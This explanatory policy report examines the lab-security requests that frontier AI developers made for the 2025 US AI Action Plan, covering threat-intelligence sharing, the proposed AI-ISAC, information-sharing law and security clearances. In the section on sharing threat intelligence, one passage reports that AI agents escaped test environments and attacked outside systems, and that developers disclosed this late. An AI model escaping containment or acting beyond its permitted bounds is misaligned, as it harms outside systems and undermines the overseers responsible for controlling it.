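# What frontier AI developers asked of the US government on lab security in March 2025, and what the AI Action Plan adopted

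## The 2025 consultation, the companies' filings and the threat of theft

In March 2025, some frontier AI developers asked the US government for help with lab security, which means protecting a developer's models, research secrets, staff and computing sites against theft, sabotage and spying. Frontier developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their most valuable property is digital and so easy to copy, and foreign intelligence services are among those who may want it, so they have a reason to seek government help that most software firms do without. They made these requests after the Trump administration invited public proposals for its AI Action Plan, a statement of what federal agencies should do about artificial intelligence. The White House published the finished plan on 23 July 2025.

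### How the consultation ran

President Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). His assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked, and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy.

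The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting, chose to consult people outside government, though the order did not require it. The request went out on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), with replies due by 15 March. That is 37 days, although the White House (2025) later wrote of a "seven-week span". Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, and OSTP promised only to consider the comments.

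Every respondent had to declare that its filing contained no confidential business information and that the government could reuse the text without attribution. A company could hardly explain where its defences were weak under those terms, so the filings contain requests and general arguments but almost no evidence of how secure any laboratory was. Because the government could reuse text without credit, it is also hard to prove that a given line of the plan came from a given company.

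OSTP suggested about twenty topics, from chips and energy to copyright and export controls. They included cybersecurity and security "against AI model attacks" but not the theft of models, so any company that wrote about theft chose the subject itself.

The government published 10,068 responses online after removing duplicates and off-topic replies, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the archive page of NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected them. Only about 755 came from companies, non-profits, universities and other organisations, by the count in *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rest came from individuals, nearly all of them worried about copyright and the use of creative work in training, so the developers' requests for lab security are a small part of the record.

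### Three filings

Anthropic filed first, on 6 March. Half of its ten-page submission (Anthropic, 2025) is about national security and half about prosperity. The national security half has a section on lab security, headed "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs". It contains a paragraph of argument and eight requests, including channels for exchanging threat intelligence with the spy agencies, faster security clearances and new standards for computing clusters. In the chapter on energy, the company also warned that developers who go abroad for cheap electricity, and keep their models there, could expose those models to theft. In the conclusion, it asked the administration to encourage AI companies to share more about how they prevent their models from being stolen. This is an unusual request for a company to make, since it would bring scrutiny on Anthropic as well as on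 its rivals.

The urgency came partly from Anthropic's expectation that what it called powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. On that schedule, a government that took two years to set up a clearance process or write a standard would finish too late.

OpenAI's filing came a week later, on 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) filled the 15 permitted pages with a long covering letter and chapters on preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law), export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption of AI. None of the chapters is specifically about lab security. The requests that bear on it are scattered, and each supports the aims of the chapter it appears in. Classified threat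 intelligence appears in the preemption chapter, as one benefit of a voluntary partnership that would also give companies relief from state AI laws. The protection of models and the vetting of personnel appear in the exports chapter, among the conditions that the United States might set for data centres in friendly countries. Faster facility clearances, which allow a company to hold or work with classified information, appear under government adoption, because OpenAI wanted to build custom models for national security agencies.

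Google filed on the same day. Its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) covers investment, government adoption and international policy, with a few sentences of security requests on the ninth page. Google proposed joint research and pilot projects on data centre security, chip security and confidential computing (hardware that keeps data and models encrypted or isolated during processing), and asked for "expanded threat sharing with industry". In a clause on the next page, it suggested that the Commerce Department could develop guidelines for security protocols. Google presented its proposals as help for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity in general, and made no separate argument about stolen models.

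A filing of this sort records what a company wants from the government, so the space the three companies gave to theft is not a reliable ranking of how much they feared it. Google runs a global cloud business with a large security staff of its own, and may simply have wanted less. The space does give some indication of how prominent the issue was. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, compared filings from these three companies and a number of think tanks and trade bodies, and found that they converged on energy, preemption, export controls, AI adoption, national security and copyright. It did not list the physical and digital protection of the laboratories as a separate theme.

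### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the developer's software shows the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to improve the model's predictions. The numbers stay fixed after training ends. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable chips and a fairly standard program for running models can use the model without paying to train it.

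A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Ordinary customers send their requests to the company's servers, where the company can refuse a request, look for patterns of misuse or close an account. It can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on someone else's computers. The thief can also train the copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

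The file is big by household standards and small by those of a data centre. Take a model with a trillion weights (an illustrative figure, since developers seldom publish the size of their best models) and suppose that each weight takes two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

Copying the file would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection, and 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second. The whole file would also fit on a consumer portable drive.

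A developer could defend against this by capping the traffic that can leave the machines holding the weights. At one megabit a second, copying the weights out would take roughly six months instead of 44 hours, which would give someone time to notice. Such a cap is hard to apply to a popular model because every group of servers that answers customers needs a copy of the weights. It also would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, or protect research secrets. A new training method may be worth as much as a finished model, and one engineer can explain it to another in conversation.

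Anthropic gave three reasons to expect theft. First, it said the next generations of models will be highly capable and economically valuable. Second, it wrote that individual AI systems already "command valuations in the high billions of dollars", but it cited no source, and theTclaim fits AI companies better than single models. Third, the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to slow the development of powerful AI there, and a state that steals a finished model gets what those chips are used to produce without needing the chips. Anthropic argued that even a single theft could significantly harm the whole system of export controls.

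Anthropic's concern has considerable merit but is overstated. Stolen weights still need chips to run on, and a state that wanted to offer the model to millions of users would need a great many. The export controls of the time left a gap here. In the same filing, Anthropic complained that they did not cover the H20, a chip designed for sale to China that was poor at initial training but excelled at generating text. The availability of such chips would have made stolen weights more useful. But a stolen model also loses value with age. Lehane put the fall in the cost of using a given level of AI at about tenfold every twelve months. If that is even roughly right, a stolen model would be worth much less within a year, and the thief would have to keep stealing new ones. A single theft therefore looks more like a large one-off leak than the end of export controls. Lasting access to a laboratory's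 systems, which would yield each new model and the methods behind it, would come close to what Anthropic feared.

In March 2025 the usual measure of a laboratory's security was the set of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation that works extensively for the government. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional attackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. The RAND group judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community, which is the best argument for developers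 to ask the government for help.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had tightened the protection of its weights for a new model, partly by limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. It acknowledged that this standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, which are the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. This is the company's own description of its defences, not an outside audit.

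### From the filings to the plan

The companies differed over the future of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced models. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve it and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with developers. Lehane suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" through which AI companies would deal with the federal government. On 3 June 2025, before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as he announced in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

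Lutnick gave the centre six tasks, which staff listed for a congressional hearing in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It was to:

- serve as industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research;
- evaluate AI capabilities and national security risks, such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, in unclassified work;
- lead evaluations of American and adversary systems;
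- coordinate evaluation methods with other agencies;
- make voluntary agreements with companies;
- help write guidelines and shape international standards.

The testing that Anthropic wanted to keep survived, and the first task closely resembles the "front door" that OpenAI wanted. Neither match proves that the companies influenced the decision, since the administration was hostile to the old institute's name and origins and had its own reasons to remake it. None of the six tasks was to help laboratories prevent theft, though the last leaves room for guidelines on the subject.

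The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July, 181 days after the order. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held the three advisers' posts, signed the introduction, which describes the plan's contents as "policy recommendations" (copy on Ernest Chiang's website). Good Morning America (2025) reported 24 pages and more than 90 federal actions, while IAPP gave the length as 28 pages. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists the actions under 30 headings in three pillars: 15 on speeding up innovation, eight on infrastructure, and seven on international diplomacy and security.

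The plan's recommended actions are not legally binding, and IAPP describes the plan as an advisory document with no direct authority over what the government does. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders, which bind federal agencies within the limits of presidential power. They cover ideological bias in the models that agencies buy, permits for data centres, and the export of American AI, but he issued no order that day on protecting laboratories.

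The recommendations still carry political weight. Agency heads answer to the president, and OSTP is responsible for overseeing how they carry out the plan. A recommendation may be enough for an agency that already has the necessary powers and money, but otherwise Congress has to act. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption required Congress to act. CAISI also depends on a secretary's decision. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed a bill to authorise a similar centre by law, and in January 2026, before its hearing with Kratsios, it was still asking which legislation should accompany the plan.

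Much then depends on how the drafters worded each item. In *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, each heading opens with a short statement of the problem and then lists actions. The plan assigns many of these to a lead agency, but not others, such as a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations. The verbs range from "publish" and "revise" down to "explore". Under the heading on evaluating AI models, the drafters told CAISI to convene meetings at least twice a year, which anyone can check. They also called for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, but set no date or budget for them, and an agency can leave an item like this undone for years without breaking any rule.

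## Sharing threat intelligence between the labs and the intelligence agencies

All three companies asked the government for more threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, by what methods and against which targets. A lab's security team usually sees an attack only once it has reached the company's network, and then may see little more than an odd login or a connection to an unfamiliar server. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may know who rents the server, what else those attackers have broken into and what their superiors want them to steal. Commercial security firms sell some of this information, but they cannot listen in on a foreign intelligence service.

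### Three requests

Anthropic made the most specific request. It wanted classified and unclassified channels between American frontier labs and US intelligence agencies, modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) through which firms in sectors such as banking and electricity already exchange warnings. The channels would carry ordinary cyber threat intelligence and anything either side had noticed about people, especially foreigners, misusing AI models.

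By reporting misuse, the labs would supply intelligence to the agencies as well as receive it. The company that runs a model is far better placed than the NSA to notice that a group of accounts is using it to break into other firms. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It closed the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities without a new channel for sharing intelligence. A standing channel would have helped mostly by letting the agencies share what they knew with Anthropic, since they might have recognised the hackers sooner or known what else they were doing.

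OpenAI's request was part of a larger bargain. Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share with the government what they had learned and, where appropriate, give it access. The Commerce Department would run the partnership as a single "front door" and bring in expertise from the national security agencies. In return, companies would get:

- "the tools and classified threat intelligence" to deal with dangers that frontier models make worse, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and with foreign states, for which his example was economic espionage by China;
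- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any information they handed over;
- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI seems to have cared most about preempting state law, since the proposal appears in the preemption chapter and Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. His example of a state measure to override was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Among other things, that bill would have required developers to protect their most powerful models against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated hackers. OpenAI was therefore asking for federal help against spies and for relief from a state duty to guard against them. A company can reasonably want both, because it may prefer one national rule to fifty, but the federal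 scheme Lehane offered as a replacement was entirely voluntary.

The bargain also risked delaying warnings to labs about spies by tying them to an override of state law. The agencies can already give such warnings under their existing powers, but an override requires Congress. There is also no obvious reason to reserve warnings for participants, since the country loses as much when spies steal from a lab that doesn't participate. A single office would be useful, especially to a start-up that didn't know which agency to call. But the Commerce Department would have to obtain most of the intelligence from other agencies and then pass it on, a step that Anthropic's direct channels would avoid.

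Google addressed the subject in one sentence, asking for "expanded threat sharing with industry" to help disrupt both attacks on AI and attackers' use of AI. Anthropic had roughly the same range of information in mind. Google named no agency, did not mention classified material and attached no conditions. It also needed help less than the other two, since it owns Mandiant, a well-known firm that investigates break-ins for other companies.

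### ISACs and classified channels

An ISAC shares threat information among the organisations in one industry. President Clinton encouraged industries to create ISACs in 1998, and they now serve the owners and operators of water systems, banks, hospitals and other infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Newer ones include the Space ISAC, which dates from 2019, its board chair told a House subcommittee (Visner, 2026).

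Suppose a hospital's security team finds a web page imitating its staff login. The team sends the page's address to the health sector's ISAC, whose analysts check it, remove the hospital's name and mark how widely recipients may pass it on. They then send it to the other members, who can block the page before any of their staff open it. Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* mentions that the health sector's ISAC also compiles daily reports from public sources.

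The arrangement works because competing firms face the same attackers and information can move freely between them. But anything that hundreds of firms can read has to be fairly harmless if it leaks, which excludes most of what an intelligence agency knows. It is also harder to keep victims anonymous in AI. Removing a hospital's name from an alert hides it among thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. If an alert described a break-in at an unusually large training cluster, rivals could probably guess whose it was.

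In a classified channel, the government owns the information, and the agency that collected it decides who may see it. The recipient needs a personnel clearance, which is the government's approval for a named person to see classified information, and a reason to know the specific information being shared. She normally reads it in an approved room, leaves her phone outside and cannot take the details back to her desk. She might learn that a specific foreign ministry has ordered its hackers to obtain a specific model, which an ISAC alert would not include.

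A company leader who receives a classified briefing cannot email its contents to the engineers who run the servers. The briefing can persuade leaders to spend more on guarding against insiders, or to move the model weights to a better protected site, but it is a poor way to get a malicious address blocked within the hour. Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask for both classified and unclassified channels.

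### One warning, step by step

Suppose the NSA is watching a server abroad that a foreign intelligence service uses, and sees data arriving from a machine inside an American lab. Its analysts must first work out whose machine it is. Their rules require them to hide the names of American people and companies in most reports, so someone has to approve giving the lab's name to the officials who will warn it.

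The agency then has to decide whom to warn. The staff who arranged the surveillance may object to warning anyone, because when the lab cuts the connection, the spies will wonder how it found them and may abandon a server that the NSA has spent years learning to watch. If the warning stays classified, the lab also needs someone with the right clearance to read it, and even the chief executive may not read it without one. A large cloud company probably has several people with that clearance, but a young lab may have none, or only one, who may be unavailable.

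Agencies usually get around this by writing a version without the secrets, called a tearline because it once sat below a line on the page where the reader could tear it off. It might list things for the lab to look for, such as traffic to a certain address or a file with a certain name, but it would leave out who the spies are and how the government knows. Every office that contributed to the original report may have to agree to the wording, as may any foreign ally that supplied part of the information.

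This can take too long. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. If the agencies need three days to agree on a tearline, the warning reaches the lab more than a day after the whole model has been copied. A late warning is still useful if the spies plan to stay for months and take each new model as it appears. Officials can also remove so much detail that nobody acts on the warning. A busy security team that receives only an internet address may treat it like the thousand other alerts it received that week, because it lacks the context that would have shown the warning was urgent.

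Next, someone delivers the warning. In the United States, this is often an FBI agent. It helps if the agent and the lab's head of security already know each other, because a stranger who calls claiming to be from the FBI and asks about the network could easily be part of the attack.

The lab's engineers then copy the infected machine's memory for evidence, trace the accounts that the intruder used, change the passwords and keys, and limit what can leave the network. They may find other addresses and malicious files that the NSA had not seen. If the lab reports these, the agencies can search for the same intruder elsewhere, and may find that he has also broken into a second lab that hasn't noticed.

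The company's lawyers are likely to intervene here. The logs may contain customers' private data. A regulator might read the report and open an investigation, a journalist might obtain it under freedom of information law, and investors might sue. Even if none of this happens, customers may hear that the company could not protect its own systems.

Recent conduct suggests that AI developers share this reluctance. During 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed several cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. A lab robbed by spies could expect more sympathy, since those incidents were the companies' own fault, but it would have many of the same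 reasons to delay disclosure.

### The 2015 law and its short extensions

Congress tried to remove some of these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Sharing under the law is voluntary. The law is usually abbreviated as CISA 2015 and is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also called CISA, which is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies defend themselves.

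The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) shields companies that share threat information. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main protections. Companies do not face antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information with each other, and they cannot be sued for monitoring their own systems for attacks. Information they give the government is exempt from freedom of information requests and keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

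These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are technical descriptions of an attack and ways of stopping it. The reply in the example above fits well because it contains addresses and malicious files, but Anthropic's reports of model misuse often would not. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is not attacking a computer system, and Congress expressly excluded conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. To be immune from lawsuits for sharing with the government, a lab also generally has to use Homeland Security's own system. A lab that sent its findings straight to the NSA, through the sort of channel Anthropic wanted, might therefore have had less protection than one that used Homeland Security's system.

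The law expired after ten years on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which lasted to the end of September and covered the earlier gap (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In September 2026 Congress included the law in another stopgap budget. The House passed the budget, which extended the law to 11 December, by 370 votes to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

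Most of Congress seems to want a longer renewal. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech. The House has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the law to 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations wrote on 1 November asking for the final version to keep this. But according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate had not begun to debate its own defence bill after a vote to do so failed in July. In mid-November the law had less than a month left, and Congress had not agreed on a successor.

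The effect of the lapses is less clear than the business lobby suggests. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to repair the gap later, as it did. Even before 2025, legal protection was not enough to keep companies sharing. In 2024 Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators passing through the department's automated system had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force.

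There is better evidence that closing a less well-known forum did harm. In March 2025, the month AI companies sent filings asking to share more with the government, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For almost twenty years, CIPAC had let infrastructure companies discuss their weaknesses with officials in private, exempt from the rule that advisory meetings must be open to the public. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, some sectors then reduced their contact with the government because they lacked clear legal protection, and the oil and gas industry stopped some of its sharing (FDD 2026).

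The department announced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026. It has four types of council, which can operate for two years unless the secretary extends them (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). CyberScoop reported that intelligence agencies will be able to use it to deal with the operators of water, power, internet and telecommunications systems. This is close to what Anthropic wanted for the labs. But the charter leaves out the liability protection that companies had valued most in the old council. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, complained about this in Health SystemCIO's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

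AI developers also have to worry about antitrust law when they talk to each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of violating antitrust law by agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The 2015 law would protect a meeting where these companies exchanged the addresses of hostile servers, but not a discussion there of when each planned to release its next model.

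### Arrangements that labs could already use

The NSA has run a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center since 2020. The centre is in an unclassified building outside the agency's headquarters fence, so that NSA analysts can meet company engineers who have no security clearance. They compare what the agency sees abroad with what the companies see on their own networks, and the agency offers defence contractors some free protective services. In 2023 the NSA added an AI Security Center there, whose work includes protecting American AI from foreign theft. A lab could therefore already talk to the agency before the AI Action Plan, particularly if it had a Pentagon contract. In March 2025 the companies wanted a more regular arrangement that did not depend on having such a contract or knowing the right person.

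The labs also set up their own exchange, without having to wait for the government. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in what models can do. The agreement is much closer to Anthropic's idea of sharing reports of misuse than anything in the 2015 law.

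But an industry body can pass on only what its members know. According to CyberMaterial's summary, Brian Harrell, a former senior official at CISA, made this point about a private group that infrastructure companies formed after CIPAC closed. He warned that without the federal government, such groups lack both its intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum has the same difficulty. If spies have left traces in one member's network, the agreement can help the others look for them, but members won't learn through it about an operation that only the NSA has seen.

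### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan's main response to these requests was to propose a new body, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with the Commerce Department's CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", according to the plan as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Unlike earlier ISACs, which each served an industry, it would deal with a technology.

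The name comes from the same model that Anthropic had suggested, but the drafters seem to have had different users in mind. In this part of the plan, they were concerned that attackers could manipulate the AI that power companies, banks and other operators were putting into their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported the proposal in July 2025 as help for those operators in protecting their AI. A warning that someone had tampered with a model used to balance an electricity grid would clearly count as "AI-security threat information". A warning that spies were copying a lab's weights might also count, but it would be of little use to operators such as water companies.

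The wording does not make the labs members or contributors, but it does not exclude them. The labs are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) covered a report that urged the government to make them one, with CISA responsible for protecting models and data centres. A company like Google already belongs to the information technology sector because of its other businesses, but a firm that does little except train models fits that sector less well. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive's coverage assumed that AI companies would take part in the centre by exchanging information among themselves and briefing the government on what they found. This is a sensible guess about a centre with "AI" in its name, but officials had not yet settled the design.

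The plan also makes no provision for sharing classified material. It uses the word "intelligence", but ISACs handle mostly unclassified material, and the plan does not tell agencies to clear lab staff for the AI-ISAC or connect it to the NSA. Another item asks agencies to distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects, but in AGORA's copy of the text it names only government bodies as partners. A separate recommendation, on protecting American AI from theft, calls on the security agencies to work with leading developers but prescribes no channel. Google therefore got roughly what it asked for, at least on paper, while Anthropic got an unclassified centre meant mainly for other industries, with no direct channel to the intelligence agencies.

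The plan adopted only part of OpenAI's larger bargain. CAISI became a main contact for industry, as Lehane had wanted, but the plan did not promise companies classified intelligence or protection from liability in return. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. That may discourage states from passing new laws, but it gives companies no defence against existing ones.

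IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, welcomed the attention to threat sharing, but its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing ISACs instead of creating a new one. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that position, but the argument is fair. A bank that uses AI already receives warnings from its own sector's ISAC, and most attacks on its AI systems will begin with the same stolen passwords and unpatched software as any other attack. The case for a new body is stronger for the labs, because fewer organisations share their problems.

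By February 2026 the government had only a draft proposal for the centre. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters on 3 February that it was "a pre-decisional memo right now", with several options still open and no launch date, Nextgov reported. He did not want to duplicate what companies were already doing or create a government body that ran parallel to the industry's own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. These are real design problems, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement had made the risk of a parallel body more pressing. But six months after the plan came out, officials had still not decided what the centre would be.

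By December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened, and others had begun to propose alternatives. In July, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts from different organisations would combine what they know. The title refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release the company had delayed because of its skill at hacking.

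Two of the agencies that the AI-ISAC depended on were also in poor condition. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, was trying to rebuild its depleted staff in February. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of the new task force. CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director and just $10 million a year. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The company evidently still wanted CAISI as its point of contact with the government, and could see that it had little funding.

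The administration did build one channel, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Advanced models had become so good at finding flaws that software maintainers could not keep up. AI developers and infrastructure companies report the flaws they find, and engineers from industry and government check the reports, remove duplicates and decide what to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

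Gold Eagle shows that the government can set up a sharing scheme within weeks when the White House sees an emergency. It may also help the labs indirectly, since they run much of the same software as everyone else. But it deals with software vulnerabilities and was not designed to warn a lab that a foreign intelligence service is trying to break in. It also relies on the 2015 law. In a July letter to House leaders, industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" if that law expired, Federal News Network reported.

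The White House task force discussed the subject again on 12 November. Emil Michael, its vice chairman and the Pentagon's head of technology, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA. The members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both ideas would mainly bring information from companies to the government, while the labs' 2025 requests were at least as much about receiving intelligence from it.

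## Security clearances for lab staff and companies

A lab employee needs a security clearance to read a classified warning. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the government to grant clearances faster, but they asked for different kinds.

Among its proposals for protecting labs, Anthropic asked the government to expedite personnel clearances, which are held by individuals, "for industry professionals to aid collaboration". It didn't specify how many people, which agency or what clearance level. Judging by its other proposals for protecting labs, the collaboration would mean sharing threat intelligence and helping intelligence agencies track foreign AI progress.

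OpenAI wanted facility clearances, which apply to a company, not a building. Lehane wrote that getting one can take "a year or longer" and asked for faster treatment of frontier labs committed to national security work. He wanted agencies to fund pilot projects and custom models for tasks such as geospatial intelligence (the analysis of maps and satellite images) or secret nuclear work. These models would be trained on classified data, which a lab would have to handle to build them. Better protection for OpenAI's own models would have been a by-product. He also suggested counting a facility clearance in a company's favour when the government approves AI tools for federal use.

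Google asked for neither kind of clearance. Its cloud business already had approval to host top secret data, so it had less to gain. It did ask the government to make it easier for national security agencies to use commercial, unclassified computing, which would let more people work with those agencies without a clearance.

The two requests depend on each other. Under the ordinary rules, a company's employees cannot see classified information until the government has granted the company a facility clearance, which requires first clearing certain senior people there. Faster personnel clearances would do little for a lab without a facility clearance, unless its staff could use one of the few ways around the requirement.

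### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance, under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. For defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then handles the case in roughly these steps:

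1. The sponsor explains to DCSA what classified information the company needs and for which contract or agreement.
2. DCSA accepts the sponsorship and sends the company an email that starts the clock. By day 20 the company must supply its governance documents, a chart of its owners and Standard Form 328, a signed certificate about foreign interests.
3. By day 45 the managers who need clearances must submit their own investigation requests and fingerprints. They include the senior manager responsible for the company, a facility security officer and an official in charge of preventing insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these posts.
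4. DCSA assesses the ownership and any other risks. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) classed 80 per cent of cases as simple and 20 per cent as complex.
5. If DCSA finds a risk, it negotiates protective measures with the company before it decides.

The company needs a separate approval to store classified documents on its premises. Without it, staff must read them somewhere else.

The sponsorship rule limits the number of cleared companies. Each additional one creates more places where secrets can leak and more work for the government, which pays for the investigations. The rule also forbids companies to use a clearance in advertising, since some would otherwise want one mainly to impress customers. But the sponsorship rule suits lab security badly, because a foreign intelligence service may target a lab that has no government contract, and being a target doesn't get the lab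 a sponsor.

An agency that wanted to help could probably use a limited clearance, which the rule allows for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". The agency has to show a compelling need, explain why it wants only a limited clearance and accept the risk in writing. A foreign spying campaign against a particular lab looks like such a circumstance, although the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of contracts.

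DCSA publishes no average processing time, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers. Lehane's "a year or longer" is therefore hard to check. DCSA receives about 1,500 to 1,700 packages of documents a year and returns 67 per cent because something is missing or incomplete. A common mistake is to send a chart of the company's staff instead of its owners. In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two counts earlier. That drop is little help in estimating how long a lab with complicated finances would wait.

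### How a person gets a personnel clearance

The company's security officer starts the process by requesting a clearance for a named employee. Under the rule in eCFR, the employee must need classified information to carry out a classified contract, and the company must keep its requests to a minimum. It may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" for possible later use.

The employee proves that she is a US citizen and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on subjects including her past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The security officer may review the form only to check that it is complete. Investigators then search records and, where necessary, interview her and people who know her. Top secret clearances require a deeper investigation than secret ones, and some agencies add a polygraph test. The government, not the employer, decides whether to grant the clearance.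 If it approves her, she signs a non-disclosure agreement.

To read the most sensitive intelligence, a person with a clearance also needs approval from the agency that controls it. A lab executive with an ordinary secret clearance might therefore be unable to read what the NSA had learned from a foreign intelligence service's communications.

At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, a secret case took 109 days against a target of 40, and a top secret case took 220 days against a target of 75, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, another guide on the same site. Lehane's estimate is plausible at those speeds. If a lab's managers needed top secret clearances and submitted their forms on day 45 of the facility process, they would wait until about day 265, nearly nine months into the process, even if DCSA accepted all the company's paperwork the first time and had no concerns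 about its owners.

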